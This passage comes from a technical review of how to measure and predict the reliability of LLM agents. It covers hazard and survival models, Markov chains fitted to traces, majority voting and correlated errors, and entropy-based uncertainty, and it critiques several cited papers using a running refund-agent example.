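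A result in *Beyond pass@1* casts doubt on treating a short task as the beginning of a long one. GLM-4.5 Air ended 1% of its short runs without completing the first subtask, compared with 25% of its very long runs. The paper attributes this to errors that persist from step to step. But the first subtask of a long task may instead be harder or longer, since these runs failed before finishing it.

Mittal (2026) controlled length more strictly in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, giving nine models artificial tasks made of 2 to 32 repeated operations, such as updating account balances or following a chain of hidden links. A geometric curve fitted the results better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. This curve corresponds to a constant hazard per step, where each step succeeds with the same probability r and a task of H steps succeeds with probability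 r^H.

The paper's own projections do not follow that law. Mittal reports an average per-step reliability of 0.61 and projects a success rate of 0.42 at eight steps and 0.24 at 100 steps. The law would give 0.61⁸, or 0.02, at eight steps and less than 10⁻¹⁸ at 100. No single value of r fits both projections, because 0.42 at eight steps requires 0.897 and 0.24 at 100 steps requires 0.986. He may have calculated a curve for each model and task and then averaged the curves, in which case the combinations with r close to 1 would dominate at long lengths, just as easy tasks do in a pooled hazard. The projections are therefore unsuitable for planning with an agent whose per-step reliability is known.

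Mittal also argues that the hazard rises during a run, because average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. This drop doesn't show that the hazard rises, because the average includes runs that have already gone wrong. Mittal notes that agents rarely recover from an error, so accuracy would fall even if the hazard were constant. With a 10% hazard at each step and no recovery, 90% of runs are correct at step 1 and 35% at step 10.

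His task of following hidden links offers better evidence, since a chain of 16 links is much like a longer version of a chain of eight. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with two and four links, 87% of the time with eight, and 13% with 16. A constant hazard would have given 0.87², or 76%, at 16. Llama-3.3-70B dropped from 67% to zero. These drops suggest that the risk grew with the number of steps. But the published rates seem to come from about 15 runs each, and three of the nine models did better on some longer chains than on shorter ones, which can't happen if the longer chain is the same task continued. The models, which include Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, are also old.

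Mittal tested whether long runs fail because the model has more text to read. Shortening the visible history made success fall faster as the number of operations grew. Giving all the operations in a single message lowered success overall but left the rate of decline about the same. In these tasks, the number of dependent operations therefore seems to matter more than the length of the text, although shortening the history also removed some of the model's earlier working.

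### Survival curves for runs that end early

Some runs stop before anyone can see whether they would have failed. A customer may leave in the middle of a dispute, or a test may reach its step limit. Statisticians call this *censoring*: the run shows only that the time to failure is longer than the time observed. The Kaplan-Meier estimator uses such runs for as long as they last:

S(t) = product over steps i up to t of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

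where dᵢ is the number of failures at step i and nᵢ is the number of runs still going just before it. Suppose 100 disputes begin and 10 fail at step 2. Another 30 customers leave after step 3, and 12 of the remaining 60 disputes fail at step 5. The estimate is 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72. Counting 22 failures out of 100 would give 0.78, because it treats every customer who left as a success, while dropping those customers altogether would give 0.69. The estimator assumes that the runs that ended early had the same risk as the others. If customers leave because the agent is getting confused, 0.72 is too optimistic.

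Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, used these curves on 84,540 runs of a task modelled on the marshmallow test of children's patience. At each of 20 steps, an agent could wait for a larger reward or take a smaller one, which ended the run and counted as failure. Every other run lasted to step 20, so the curve is just the share of runs in which the agent was still waiting at each step.

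About 6.2% of the agents took the reward at the first step, and the paper gives a total of 17.6% for the whole run. If the later failures were spread evenly over the remaining 19 steps, the hazard was about 0.7% per step, so the risk dropped sharply after the first step. These data show when in a run the agents failed, which METR's success rates do not. But the figures pool eight models with different patterns. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a nearly flat hazard, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1 failed mostly at the start, and Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had a second period of risk near the end.

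To separate such influences, Bogdanov and colleagues fitted a discrete-time hazard model, a logistic regression with one row of data for each step of each run:

log[λᵢ(t) / (1 − λᵢ(t))] = αₜ + Xᵢβ

The term αₜ lets the baseline risk take any value at each step, and Xᵢ contains the model and the experimental conditions for run i. Each coefficient in β is the effect of one condition on the log-odds of failing at the next step. Telling the agent to play a child rather than an adult multiplied the odds of failing by 8.65, and telling it to play an elderly person multiplied them by 5.60.

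An agent told to play an impatient child is arguably following its instructions when it takes the marshmallow, so these failures are weak evidence of whether a refund agent will lose track of a dispute. The method is easier to apply to other agents than the numbers are. A shop could include the type of request, the agent version and the number of tool errors so far in Xᵢ, and check whether αₜ still rises or falls. Unrecorded differences between requests would still affect αₜ and make the hazard appear to decline more than it does.

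## Reliability calculated from steps and components

A developer who knows how often an agent gets a single step right can estimate how often it will complete a whole run. The simplest method is the *series rule*, which engineers use for systems that fail if any part fails. If a run needs n steps and each succeeds with probability p, the run succeeds with probability p^n. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would complete 0.99^100, or about 37%, of its 100-step runs.

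The rule assumes that steps fail independently, that the agent never recovers from an error, and that every step must succeed for the run to succeed. The true success rate is higher if the agent recovers from some errors or if some steps are unnecessary. If the agent corrects half of its errors in time, only 0.5% of steps cause a lasting error, and it completes 0.995^100, or 61%, of its runs. If 50 of the 100 steps are unnecessary lookups, it completes 0.99^50, also 61%.

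When errors are correlated across steps, an agent usually completes more runs than p^n predicts. Suppose an agent handling 100-step disputes never makes an error on half of them and gets 98% of steps right on the other half. Its average is still 99% per step, but it completes (1 + 0.98^100)/2, or 57%, of its runs, compared with 37% under p^n, because the errors are concentrated in fewer runs. *From Determinism to Delegation* (Alenezi, 2026) instead calls p^n an upper bound in practice, because errors are often correlated and can cascade. But cascades don't push success below p^n either, since under this rule a run has already failed at its first error.

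The series rule is too optimistic when p comes from easier steps than the ones in the run. An agent that gets 99% of its first 50 steps right and 98% of the next 50 completes 22% of its runs, but a tester who measured p on short runs would predict 37%. The exact calculation multiplies together each step's chance of success given that every earlier step succeeded. The hazards inferred from time horizons don't settle whether that chance falls during a run.

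### Runs without a fixed length

The series rule also requires n to be known in advance, but an agent usually decides for itself when it has finished. An *absorbing Markov chain* removes this requirement. A run moves between working states, such as checking an order or waiting for a tool, until it enters success or failure, which it never leaves. The chance of moving to each state depends only on the current state.

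The simplest chain has one working state. Suppose that at every step the agent has a 0.10 chance of finishing successfully, a 0.02 chance of failing and a 0.88 chance of carrying on. Its chance of success within d steps is

P(d) = 0.10 × (1 + 0.88 + … + 0.88^(d−1)) = (0.10 / 0.12) × (1 − 0.88^d).

This gives 0.60 within 10 steps, 0.77 within 20 and 0.83 with no limit. A shop that raises the agent's limit from 10 steps to 20 gains 17 percentage points, and removing the limit gains only six more.

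### Recovery within a run

In that chain, every error causes the run to fail. A second working state can represent a run that has gone wrong but could still recover, such as one where the agent has opened the wrong order and not yet noticed.

| From | To on track | To in error | To success | To failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On track | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0 |
| In error | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.15 |

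The four probabilities of moving between working states form a matrix Q, and the success column forms a vector s. If e is the row vector (1, 0), which means that the run starts on track, then

P(d) = e(I + Q + … + Q^(d−1))s = e(I − Q^d)Ns, where N = (I − Q)^(−1).

Here I is the identity matrix, and N is the *fundamental matrix*. Each entry of N is the expected number of steps a run spends in one state, given the state it started in. The top row in this example is 9.09 and 0.606, so an average run spends about nine steps on track and just over half a step in error. Each step on track has a 0.10 chance of ending in success, so the success rate is 9.09 × 0.10 = 0.91. Recovering from half of the errors cuts the failure rate from 17% to 9%.

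*Measuring the Unmeasurable* uses the fundamental matrix to estimate the effect of a small design change without rerunning a benchmark. If Δ is the change in Q, the probability of eventual success changes by approximately eNΔNs. Suppose a new tool raises the chance of recovery from 0.15 to 0.20 per step and lowers the chance of failure to 0.10. A run spends 0.606 steps in error on average, each step now has an extra 0.05 chance of recovery, and the agent eventually succeeds with probability 0.909 after recovering. Multiplying these three numbers gives an estimated increase of 0.028 in the probability of success, which matches the exact calculation to three decimal places. The estimate only holds if the tool changes nothing else about the agent's behavior.

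Agents can't recover from some errors. If an agent has paid a stranger, noticing the mistake doesn't undo the payment, so a realistic chain would go directly from that step to failure.

### Fitting a chain to traces

TraceToChain, the procedure in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, estimates the states and probabilities from recorded runs. It describes each step by features such as the tool type, any error code and whether the step is a retry, then clusters similar steps into states. It then counts how often each state leads to every other state, to success and to failure.

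The procedure adds 1 to every count so that no transition has a probability of zero. With five working states, a state that occurs 40 times and never leads directly to failure gets a failure probability of 1/47, or 2.1%. This added probability matters little for an agent that often fails, but it would far exceed the refund agent's true rate of 0.15% wrong payments per request.

TraceToChain then runs two checks. The memory check tests whether the agent's next state depends on its last two states rather than just the current one, as it would if the agent retried after one tool error but gave up after two in a row. It compares the one-state and two-state versions using the Akaike information criterion, which favours a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The time check compares the predicted and observed times to success. A chain has to pass both because, on 15 artificial data sets with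 two-step memory, the memory check rejected all 15 and the time check rejected none.

A chain can pass both checks and still have the wrong success rate, because the time check uses only successful runs. In the one-state chain, changing the probabilities of success and failure from 0.10 and 0.02 to 0.06 and 0.06 leaves the distribution of times to success unchanged but lowers the probability of eventual success from 0.83 to 0.50. Anyone using the procedure should also compare predicted and observed success rates on new runs.

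TraceToChain computes intervals for its estimates with both a Bayesian formula and repeated resampling of whole traces. For example, in one set of traces the estimated chance of going from a tool call straight to success was 6.4%, with a 95% interval of 3.9% to 9.4%. For a retry it was 3.4%, with an interval of 0.4% to 9.2%.

The main test used 400 runs from each of seven controlled frameworks. TraceToChain fitted a chain to half of each framework's runs and predicted what share of the other half would succeed within each number of steps up to 50. The largest error in any framework was 0.053, and the median of the seven frameworks' largest errors was 0.048. With 200 test runs, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 0.07, so errors of this size could come from chance alone.

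However, the test runs were synthetic, generated by an absorbing chain with noise added to the features. The result therefore shows that TraceToChain can recover a chain when one generated the data, but not that real agents behave like chains. The paper leaves validation on raw trajectories from τ-bench and SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, to future work because the procedure needs consistently defined features for every step.

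### Two claims about a single chain

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* calculates pass@k, pass^k and success within a step limit from one fitted chain. This works if every run has the same chance of success but, as the paper acknowledges, not if some tasks are harder than others. For the refund agent, a single chain would give a pass^2 of 0.303 instead of the actual 0.425. The shop would need a chain for each kind of request, or at least an estimate of how much success rates vary between them.

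Pooling different tasks also undermines the Markov assumption, much as it distorts the hazard. Easy disputes tend to finish early, so the runs that last longer are more likely to be hard ones. A run's length so far therefore helps predict what happens next, even if each kind of dispute follows a Markov chain.

The paper also claims that when failures are rare, the chain reproduces the Goel-Okumoto model of how testers discover faults in software. The formulas match, since both contain 1 − e^(−bt), but the chain gives the share of runs that have succeeded after a given number of steps, while Goel-Okumoto gives the share of faults that testers have found after a given amount of testing.

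Time to success does not indicate how quickly the failure rate will fall as developers fix problems, because nobody repairs the agent during a run and the next run starts with the same probabilities. For example, an agent with a 0.10 chance of success at each step and no chance of failure finishes 88% of its runs within 20 steps. Treating that figure as the share of faults discovered would imply that 12% of the faults were still hidden, even though the agent never fails.

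### Voting and common-cause failure

Engineers can also make a system more reliable by adding spare components. Suppose three copies of the refund agent each propose a payment, and the software pays an amount only if at least two copies agree on it. If each copy is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are right is

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972.

Voting has reduced the error rate from 10% to 2.8%, counting a vote with no majority as an error.

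A *common-cause failure* occurs when a single cause makes several components fail together. Suppose an ambiguous sentence in the refund policy misleads every copy on 5% of requests, and each copy errs independently on 5.3% of the rest. Each copy is still wrong 10% of the time, but voting now helps much less.

| Number of copies | Error rate, independent errors | Error rate, half of errors shared |
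|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 5.0% |

No number of copies can bring the error rate below 5%, because they all misread the same sentence. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that the majority of a growing panel converges on the right answer, provided that shared influences never make its members more likely to be wrong than right. Correlation that only makes the members a little less accurate slows this convergence but does not prevent it.

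*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) calculates the remaining error when all the models share a normally distributed difficulty. If each model has accuracy α and the correlation between models is ρ, the error of an unlimited panel is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 90% accuracy and a correlation of 0.5, the panel is still wrong 3.5% of the time.

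### A million steps without an error

Voting can work very well when errors are close to independent. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves, so a model working alone with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would make about a thousand errors.

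They gave each move to a fresh call of a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, which saw only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The system kept sampling answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and all its errors go to the same wrong move, which is the worst case, voting picks the right move with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

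With p = 0.999, a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of solving the whole puzzle, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three, and the system solved the puzzle without an error. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task would not need many more votes per step. But the cost of running the system rises exponentially with the number of steps that each vote covers, because long sequences of moves rarely match exactly.

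The calculation assumes that every step has the same error rate and that repeated answers are independent. As evidence of independence, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 steps and found no step with an error in both runs. This test is weak because, at an error rate of 1 in 1,000, only 0.01 such steps would be expected if errors were independent. Even if double errors were 100 times more common, there would be a 37% chance of seeing none.

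The full puzzle gave better evidence, and it showed some dependence between errors. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps. This happened on many more steps when the researchers allowed long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding such answers reduced the number of double errors, probably because they were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. One step still took 18 rounds of voting.

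It is unclear how far this success carries over to other tasks. Meyerson and colleagues put a correct strategy in the prompt, so they didn't test whether the model could devise one. Voting wouldn't have corrected a wrong strategy, since every copy would have followed it. They also leave open whether important real tasks can be split into such small steps. In a refund dispute, for example, few steps have exactly one right answer, and a message already sent to a customer can't be discarded after a vote.

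### How often different models make the same mistake

Using different models instead of copies of one may not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models from different companies. As models improve, they may therefore share a larger proportion of their remaining errors.

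Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts the correlation into an effective number of independent votes. If k models have an average correlation of φ between their errors, the number is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the errors of nine models from seven families had a correlation of 0.391, which made their votes equivalent to 9/4.13, or 2.2, independent votes. The panel was right 72% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% in a simulation with independent errors. However, Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included sentences on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" were answers that many people also chose.

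A less convincing estimate comes from *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), which finds that five models were equivalent to about 1.6 independent evaluations, because the number of yes votes varied 3.1 times as much between packages as it would have if the votes were independent. This calculation counts all agreement as dependence, including agreement on the right answer. Five perfect models would always agree, so the formula would rate them as a single evaluation.

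A panel can also do worse than its best member for reasons other than correlation. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. The paper attributes the gap to correlated errors, and models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. But a majority vote also counts weak and strong models equally, which could account for part of the gap. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, though a user has no way of knowing which one.

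### Programs written by different agents

Software engineers studied shared errors long before language models. In 1986 Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-launch program, and found that the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents, using five kinds of agent software, 23 models and three programming languages. They requested 69 programs, of which 48 passed an initial screen of 200 tests, and then ran each of those 48 on a million random inputs.

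Two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common fault was drawing the circle through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle containing them, which is sometimes a different circle. Programs in different languages and from different agents shared this fault. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) likewise finds that generated programs often fail together, especially on unusual inputs. In its tests, changing the model had the largest effect, and changing the prompt had almost none.

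Voting still helped in the experiment by Ron and colleagues. Single programs failed on an average of 387 inputs, while groups of three that voted failed on an average of 131. The average for single programs is high partly because one program failed 10,469 times. Voting is good at removing an outlier like that, but it can't remove a fault that two of the three programs share. About 68% of the groups never failed, and the other 32% failed on about 416 inputs each, so in most of the failing groups at least two programs probably had the same fault.

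### Checking one model's work with another

A shop might have a second model check every refund before payment. If the agent gets 10% of refunds wrong and the checker misses 10% of errors, it is tempting to multiply the two and expect 1% of refunds to be wrong and go through. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses a model by Eckhardt and Lee to show what this leaves out. Let b(x) be the chance that the agent makes an error on request x, and t(x) the chance that the checker misses it. Then

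P(error gets through) = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t),

where E is the average over the operational profile. The covariance is positive if the requests that are hard for the agent are also hard for the checker.

Suppose both rates are 55% on the tenth of requests that involve gift cards and 5% on everything else. Each still averages 10%, but errors get through on 0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05², or 3.25%, of requests. That is 3.25 times the 1% expected if the failures were independent, and Ghanem calls this multiple the coincident-failure ratio. He suggests estimating it by comparing how often the checker misses the agent's own errors with how often it misses errors from an independent source. A shop could plant some wrong refunds written by people, though these would have to be about as hard to spot as the agent's.

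Ghanem argues that models with similar training data are likely to share blind spots even when different companies supply them. His broader hypothesis is that models which build, defend and test software fail together, though he says nobody has yet measured this directly across all three roles. He also notes that a check needn't come from another language model. A short program that compares each payment with the order total doesn't use the refund policy, so it can't misinterpret the policy. It would catch a payment of 840 dollars for an 84-dollar kettle, but not a full refund to a customer who didn't qualify for one.

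## Entropy of an agent's actions and answers

A shop would need to check fewer refunds if it could tell when the agent was unsure. Researchers often measure this uncertainty as entropy, but they use the word for at least four quantities. In the table, a token is a word or part of a word, and a state is everything the agent has seen so far.

| Quantity | Formula, in bits | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
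| Token entropy | −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w), over possible next tokens w | The model's probabilities |
| Semantic entropy | −Σ p(g) log₂ p(g), over groups g of answers with the same meaning | Several answers to the same request |
| Action entropy | Σ p(s) H(next action in state s), over states s | The model's probabilities or repeated runs; logs are enough only if the same states recur |
| Entropy rate | H(A₁, …, Aₙ) / n for a long sequence of actions | Logs of many similar runs |

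### Four tools, 1.75 bits

Suppose the agent begins each run by calling one of four tools. Its logs show that it tracks a parcel in 1/2 of runs, looks up an order in 1/4, changes an address in 1/8 and cancels an order in 1/8. The entropy of the first action is

½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits,

close to the maximum of 2 bits for four tools. But suppose half of the customers want to know where their parcel is, a quarter want a refund, and so on, and the agent always picks the matching tool. For someone who knows the request, the entropy is zero, and all 1.75 bits come from the variety of the customers. An agent that ignored the request and picked tools at random in the same proportions would leave the same counts in the log, yet its entropy would still be 1.75 bits for someone who knew the request. The shop can only tell these agents apart if it records the request next to the action.

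Knowing the earlier steps can remove uncertainty in the same way. If every run follows the five steps of a normal refund, each action makes up a fifth of the log, so the entropy of the actions is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. But the entropy rate is zero, because each step determines the next.

An entropy rate calculated from actions alone also includes uncertainty that comes from the customers. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, separate the two sources with the chain rule for entropy. If a run starts in state s₀, aₜ is the action at step t, oₜ is the result and hₜ is the history up to that point, then

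H(a₁, o₁, …, a_T, o_T | s₀) = Σ [H(aₜ | hₜ₋₁) + H(oₜ | hₜ₋₁, aₜ)].

The first term in the brackets measures uncertainty about the agent's choices, and the second measures uncertainty about the replies from its tools and customers. Adding up only the first terms doesn't give the entropy of the action sequence. For example, an agent might ask whether the kettle is broken, pay if the customer says yes and decline if she says no. Its choices have zero entropy given the history, but if both replies are equally likely, its action sequence has 1 bit of entropy.

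### Tokens and meanings

Token entropy takes almost no compute to calculate when the provider reveals the model's probabilities, but it counts different wordings of the same answer as different answers. Lin and colleagues give the example of "Paris" and "It's Paris" as answers to a question about the French capital.

Semantic entropy avoids this problem. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* to identify answers that a model had made up. The method samples several answers to a question, puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, and calculates the entropy over the groups. Suppose the refund agent answers the same late-return request ten times in ten different wordings. Six answers promise a full refund, three offer store credit and one refuses. The entropy over exact wordings is log₂ 10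 = 3.32 bits, while the semantic entropy is

−(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 1.30 bits.

Lin and colleagues point out that actions are harder to group than sentences, because whether two actions are equivalent depends on their consequences. Store credit and a bank transfer may be equivalent in the shop's accounts but not to a customer who needs the money. Sampling whole runs also takes a lot of compute.

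The relation between token entropy and failure can also change within a single step. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) compared 250 successful and 250 failed coding runs. Entropy was high while the model reasoned and fell sharply when it began to write the action. The difference in entropy between successful and failed runs reversed between the reasoning and the action, so averaging over the whole step would obscure it. The relation can also depend on the agent's software. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), wrong runs tended to be long with low entropy under one agent framework, but had higher entropy than correct runs under another. A threshold set for one agent may therefore flag the wrong cases after a change of software.

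### Certainty about the next action

Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, measured action entropy directly for a retail customer service agent. The agent could call any of 16 tools or reply to the customer, so its entropy was at most log₂ 17, or 4.09 bits. They calculated each action's probability from the probabilities that the model, Qwen3-8B, assigned to starting a tool call and to each tool's name. The median entropy was only about 0.007 bits.

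Xu and colleagues then replaced the order details returned by a tool with an error message. In 22 cases the agent's entropy had been high enough to fall noticeably, and in 15 of them the error message reduced it to almost zero. The agent may have been sure that it should try again. A false order status produced the largest increases in entropy, including one of 1.7 bits. Substituting a payment method that was not the customer's did not change the most likely next action in any of the 16 cases where the agent had been uncertain. Their measure covers which tool the agent chooses but not the account number it enters, so it could miss a refund to the wrong person.

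*When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (2026) found that when groups of agents worked on GAIA, wrong runs began with about twice the tool-call entropy of correct ones (0.057 against 0.029), and their entropy stayed high until the end. Harder questions might explain both the higher entropy and the errors.

A tester without access to probabilities can stop a run, sample the next action several times and see how often the samples agree. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tried this with GPT-4o-mini on airline tasks. They scored the method by AUROC, which Rabanser and colleagues call discrimination. The best result was 0.588, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

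### Carrying uncertainty through a run

An uncertain step may have little effect, or it can cause every later step to fail. The simplest way to estimate confidence in a whole sequence is to multiply the agent's confidence in each step. Lin and colleagues tested this on chains of questions. In the one condition where errors at different steps were clearly correlated, the product exceeded the true success rate by about 0.42 on average. Overconfidence at each step contributed 0.47 to this gap, and the correlation reduced it by only 0.05.

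SAUP, a method from 2025, instead adds up the uncertainty uₜ at each step with a weight wₜ for how critical the situation is:

U = Σ wₜuₜ.

SAUP would give more weight to doubt about a customer's identity than to doubt about how to greet her. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that SAUP improved AUROC by up to 20% over scores that use only the final step.

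UProp, also from 2025, divides the uncertainty at each step into an *intrinsic* part, which comes from the current decision, and an *extrinsic* part, which is inherited from earlier ones (*From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, 2026). Suppose a customer has two orders, and the agent is equally likely to refund either, one for 84 dollars and the other for 30. Once the agent picks an order, the amount is fixed, so the intrinsic uncertainty at the payment step is zero. But the amount still has 1 bit of entropy across runs, all inherited from the choice of order, and a monitor that looked only at the payment step would miss it.

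Both methods need repeated samples, model probabilities or labelled runs. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* describes the methods as impractical for agents that run on a closed commercial model. Lin and colleagues also describe Holistic Trajectory Calibration, a 2026 method that predicts success from features of the whole run and was tested on eight benchmarks.

Bouchard and Chauhan compared simpler scores across five models and four sets of tasks, one from the tool-use benchmark BFCL-v4 and three from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Some scores compare the original run with three more runs of the same task.

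| Basis of the score | Average AUROC | Extra work per task |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between final messages | 0.603 | Three runs |
| Token probabilities | 0.628 | None |
| Another model's view of whether runs had the same outcome | 0.686 | Three runs and three model calls |
| The agent's assessment of its own run | 0.691 | One model call |
| Agreement between the actions in different runs | 0.705 | Three runs |

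These averages overstate performance because they use the best score of each type for each model and set of tasks, selected after seeing the results. The token-based type came second to last even with a dozen or more versions to choose from. The method of combining steps could reverse the meaning of a token-based score. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, the average probability over all turns had an AUROC of 0.73, while the first turn's probability had an AUROC of 0.23. Across all the token-based scores, 91 of 240 results were below 0.5.

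Bouchard and Chauhan also adapted SAUP to these tasks. The better of their two versions averaged 0.434 on τ²-bench, which is worse than guessing. This is weak evidence against SAUP itself, since the original uses written reasoning and training labels that their data lacked. All their main scores come from finished runs, so the results don't show whether a shop could stop a bad payment in time.

### When an agent repeats its mistakes

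If an agent misreads the refund policy the same way every time, its answers have low entropy but are always wrong. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, measured how common this is by running four models ten times on each of 200 questions that require facts from several documents. When a model took at most two different sequences of actions across the ten runs of a question, it was right 82% to 87% of the time. When it took four or more, it was right 41% to 65% of the time, so variation was on average a useful warning sign of wrong answers.

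It was much less useful for the most consistent model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. About 61% of Claude's errors were on questions where it had used at most two sequences, compared with 25% for Llama 3.1 70B. A threshold on the entropy of Claude's answers caught 64% of its errors but flagged roughly half of all the questions. Once Mehta controlled for question difficulty, Claude's consistency was unrelated to its accuracy. Some of the apparent errors were marking mistakes, such as rejecting "Pasek and Paul" because the answer key had "Pasek & Paul".

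Mehta also had each model answer only when three runs agreed. This raised Claude's accuracy from 81.5% to 87.8% but left 38% of the questions unanswered. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by only about one percentage point and left 35% unanswered.

Low variation in a few runs may also be luck. On an expenses task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work, the model Doubao scored 0.10 in all three runs. Gemini scored 0.10 in its first two runs and 0.70 in its third, so the first two runs showed no variation for either model.

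The choice of what to measure also matters. In the 1,140 traces of *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, tasks where an agent's sequence of tools varied little had a success rate of 90%, compared with 61% for the others. Variation in the values the agent gave those tools had no significant relationship with success, perhaps because many of the differences, such as the wording of a search, were harmless. A shop can't assume that differences in refund amounts are harmless, so it would do best to measure the entropy of the amount separately for each kind of request and check some low-entropy refunds by hand.

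### The claim that entropy grows exponentially

Liu (2026), in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems*, proposes that the entropy of an agent system grows with the number of interaction rounds t as

S(t) = S₀e^(αt),

with α about 0.0046 for a system of five agents. S would then double every 150 rounds and grow tenfold in 500.

Shannon entropy can't keep growing like this, because an agent that chooses among eight actions has at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of entropy, which it reaches when all eight are equally likely. At this rate, an agent that started at 0.5 bits would reach that limit after about 390 rounds.

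Liu's S is instead a weighted average of three shortfalls: information lost between agents, tasks done wrongly and knowledge that is inconsistent between sessions. Calculating it requires no probability distribution over actions. An agent that always made the same mistake would have a high S but zero Shannon entropy. S also has a limit, because each shortfall lies between 0 and 1. If S starts at 0.1, the formula gives the maximum of 1 after 500 rounds and an impossible 10 after 1,000. At best, the formula could describe an early period of decline.

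Liu reports that an exponential curve fits S closely, but the paper's tables contain results from separate trials, not values of S in successive rounds. One table shows how much data stays consistent as it passes through more pipeline stages. The last column below shows what the result would be if every stage after the first preserved 85% of what it received.

| Stages | Measured consistency | With 85% preserved per stage |
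|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 87.4% | 85% |
| 3 | 74.1% | 72% |
| 5 | 51.8% | 52% |
| 10 | 23.5% | 23% |

The series rule p^n therefore fits these data well. Under that rule, the loss rises quickly at first and levels off as it approaches 100%, whereas exponential growth accelerates. The loss roughly doubled from 12.6 points at two stages to 25.9 at three, and if it had kept doubling with each stage, it would have passed 100 points at five.

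Liu also reports a decline over time in operation, which is distinct from the number of stages. Agents followed their rules 94% of the time in their first ten sessions and 61% in sessions 180 to 200. That is a good reason to monitor agents that run for months, but two points fit a straight line as well as an exponential curve. The value of α is also uncertain, because a graph in the same paper uses 0.040 for an unprotected system, almost nine times the estimate in the text.

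Liu's *Intelligence Entropy Principle and the ADE Stability Engineering Framework* (2026) calls S a "disorder degree" and describes the formula as an engineering principle, not a physical law. The paper suggests approximating S with a score called the Trust Margin. According to Liu's *ADE-PRF* (2026), the score combines 20 signals, including processor load, response length and task completion, on a scale from 0 to 100, and ranged from 53.8 to 93.0 in 15 days of operation. The score might make a good alarm, but a busy server could change it without making the agent's actions less predictable.

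## An agent's influence on its environment

An agent's actions can vary widely without affecting its environment. If every tool in the shop's system returned the same blank page, the refund agent could call the tools in any pattern without changing the customer's account. Measures of influence therefore relate an agent's actions to what happens afterwards.

### Empowerment as channel capacity

In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed treating the link between an agent's actions and its later states as a communication channel. *Empowerment* is the capacity of that channel, or the largest number of bits that the actions could carry about a later state:

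C = max I(A; S′)

Here A is the action, S′ is the later state, and the maximum is over every possible way of choosing actions.

The four tools from earlier track a parcel, look up an order, change an address and cancel an order. If each has a distinct result, the result identifies the tool, and the capacity is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If tracking a parcel and looking up an order return the same page, only three results are distinguishable, and the capacity is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. An agent that used all four tools equally often would convey only 1.5 bits, because half of its calls would return the same page. It can reach 1.58 bits only by producing each of the three results a third of the time.

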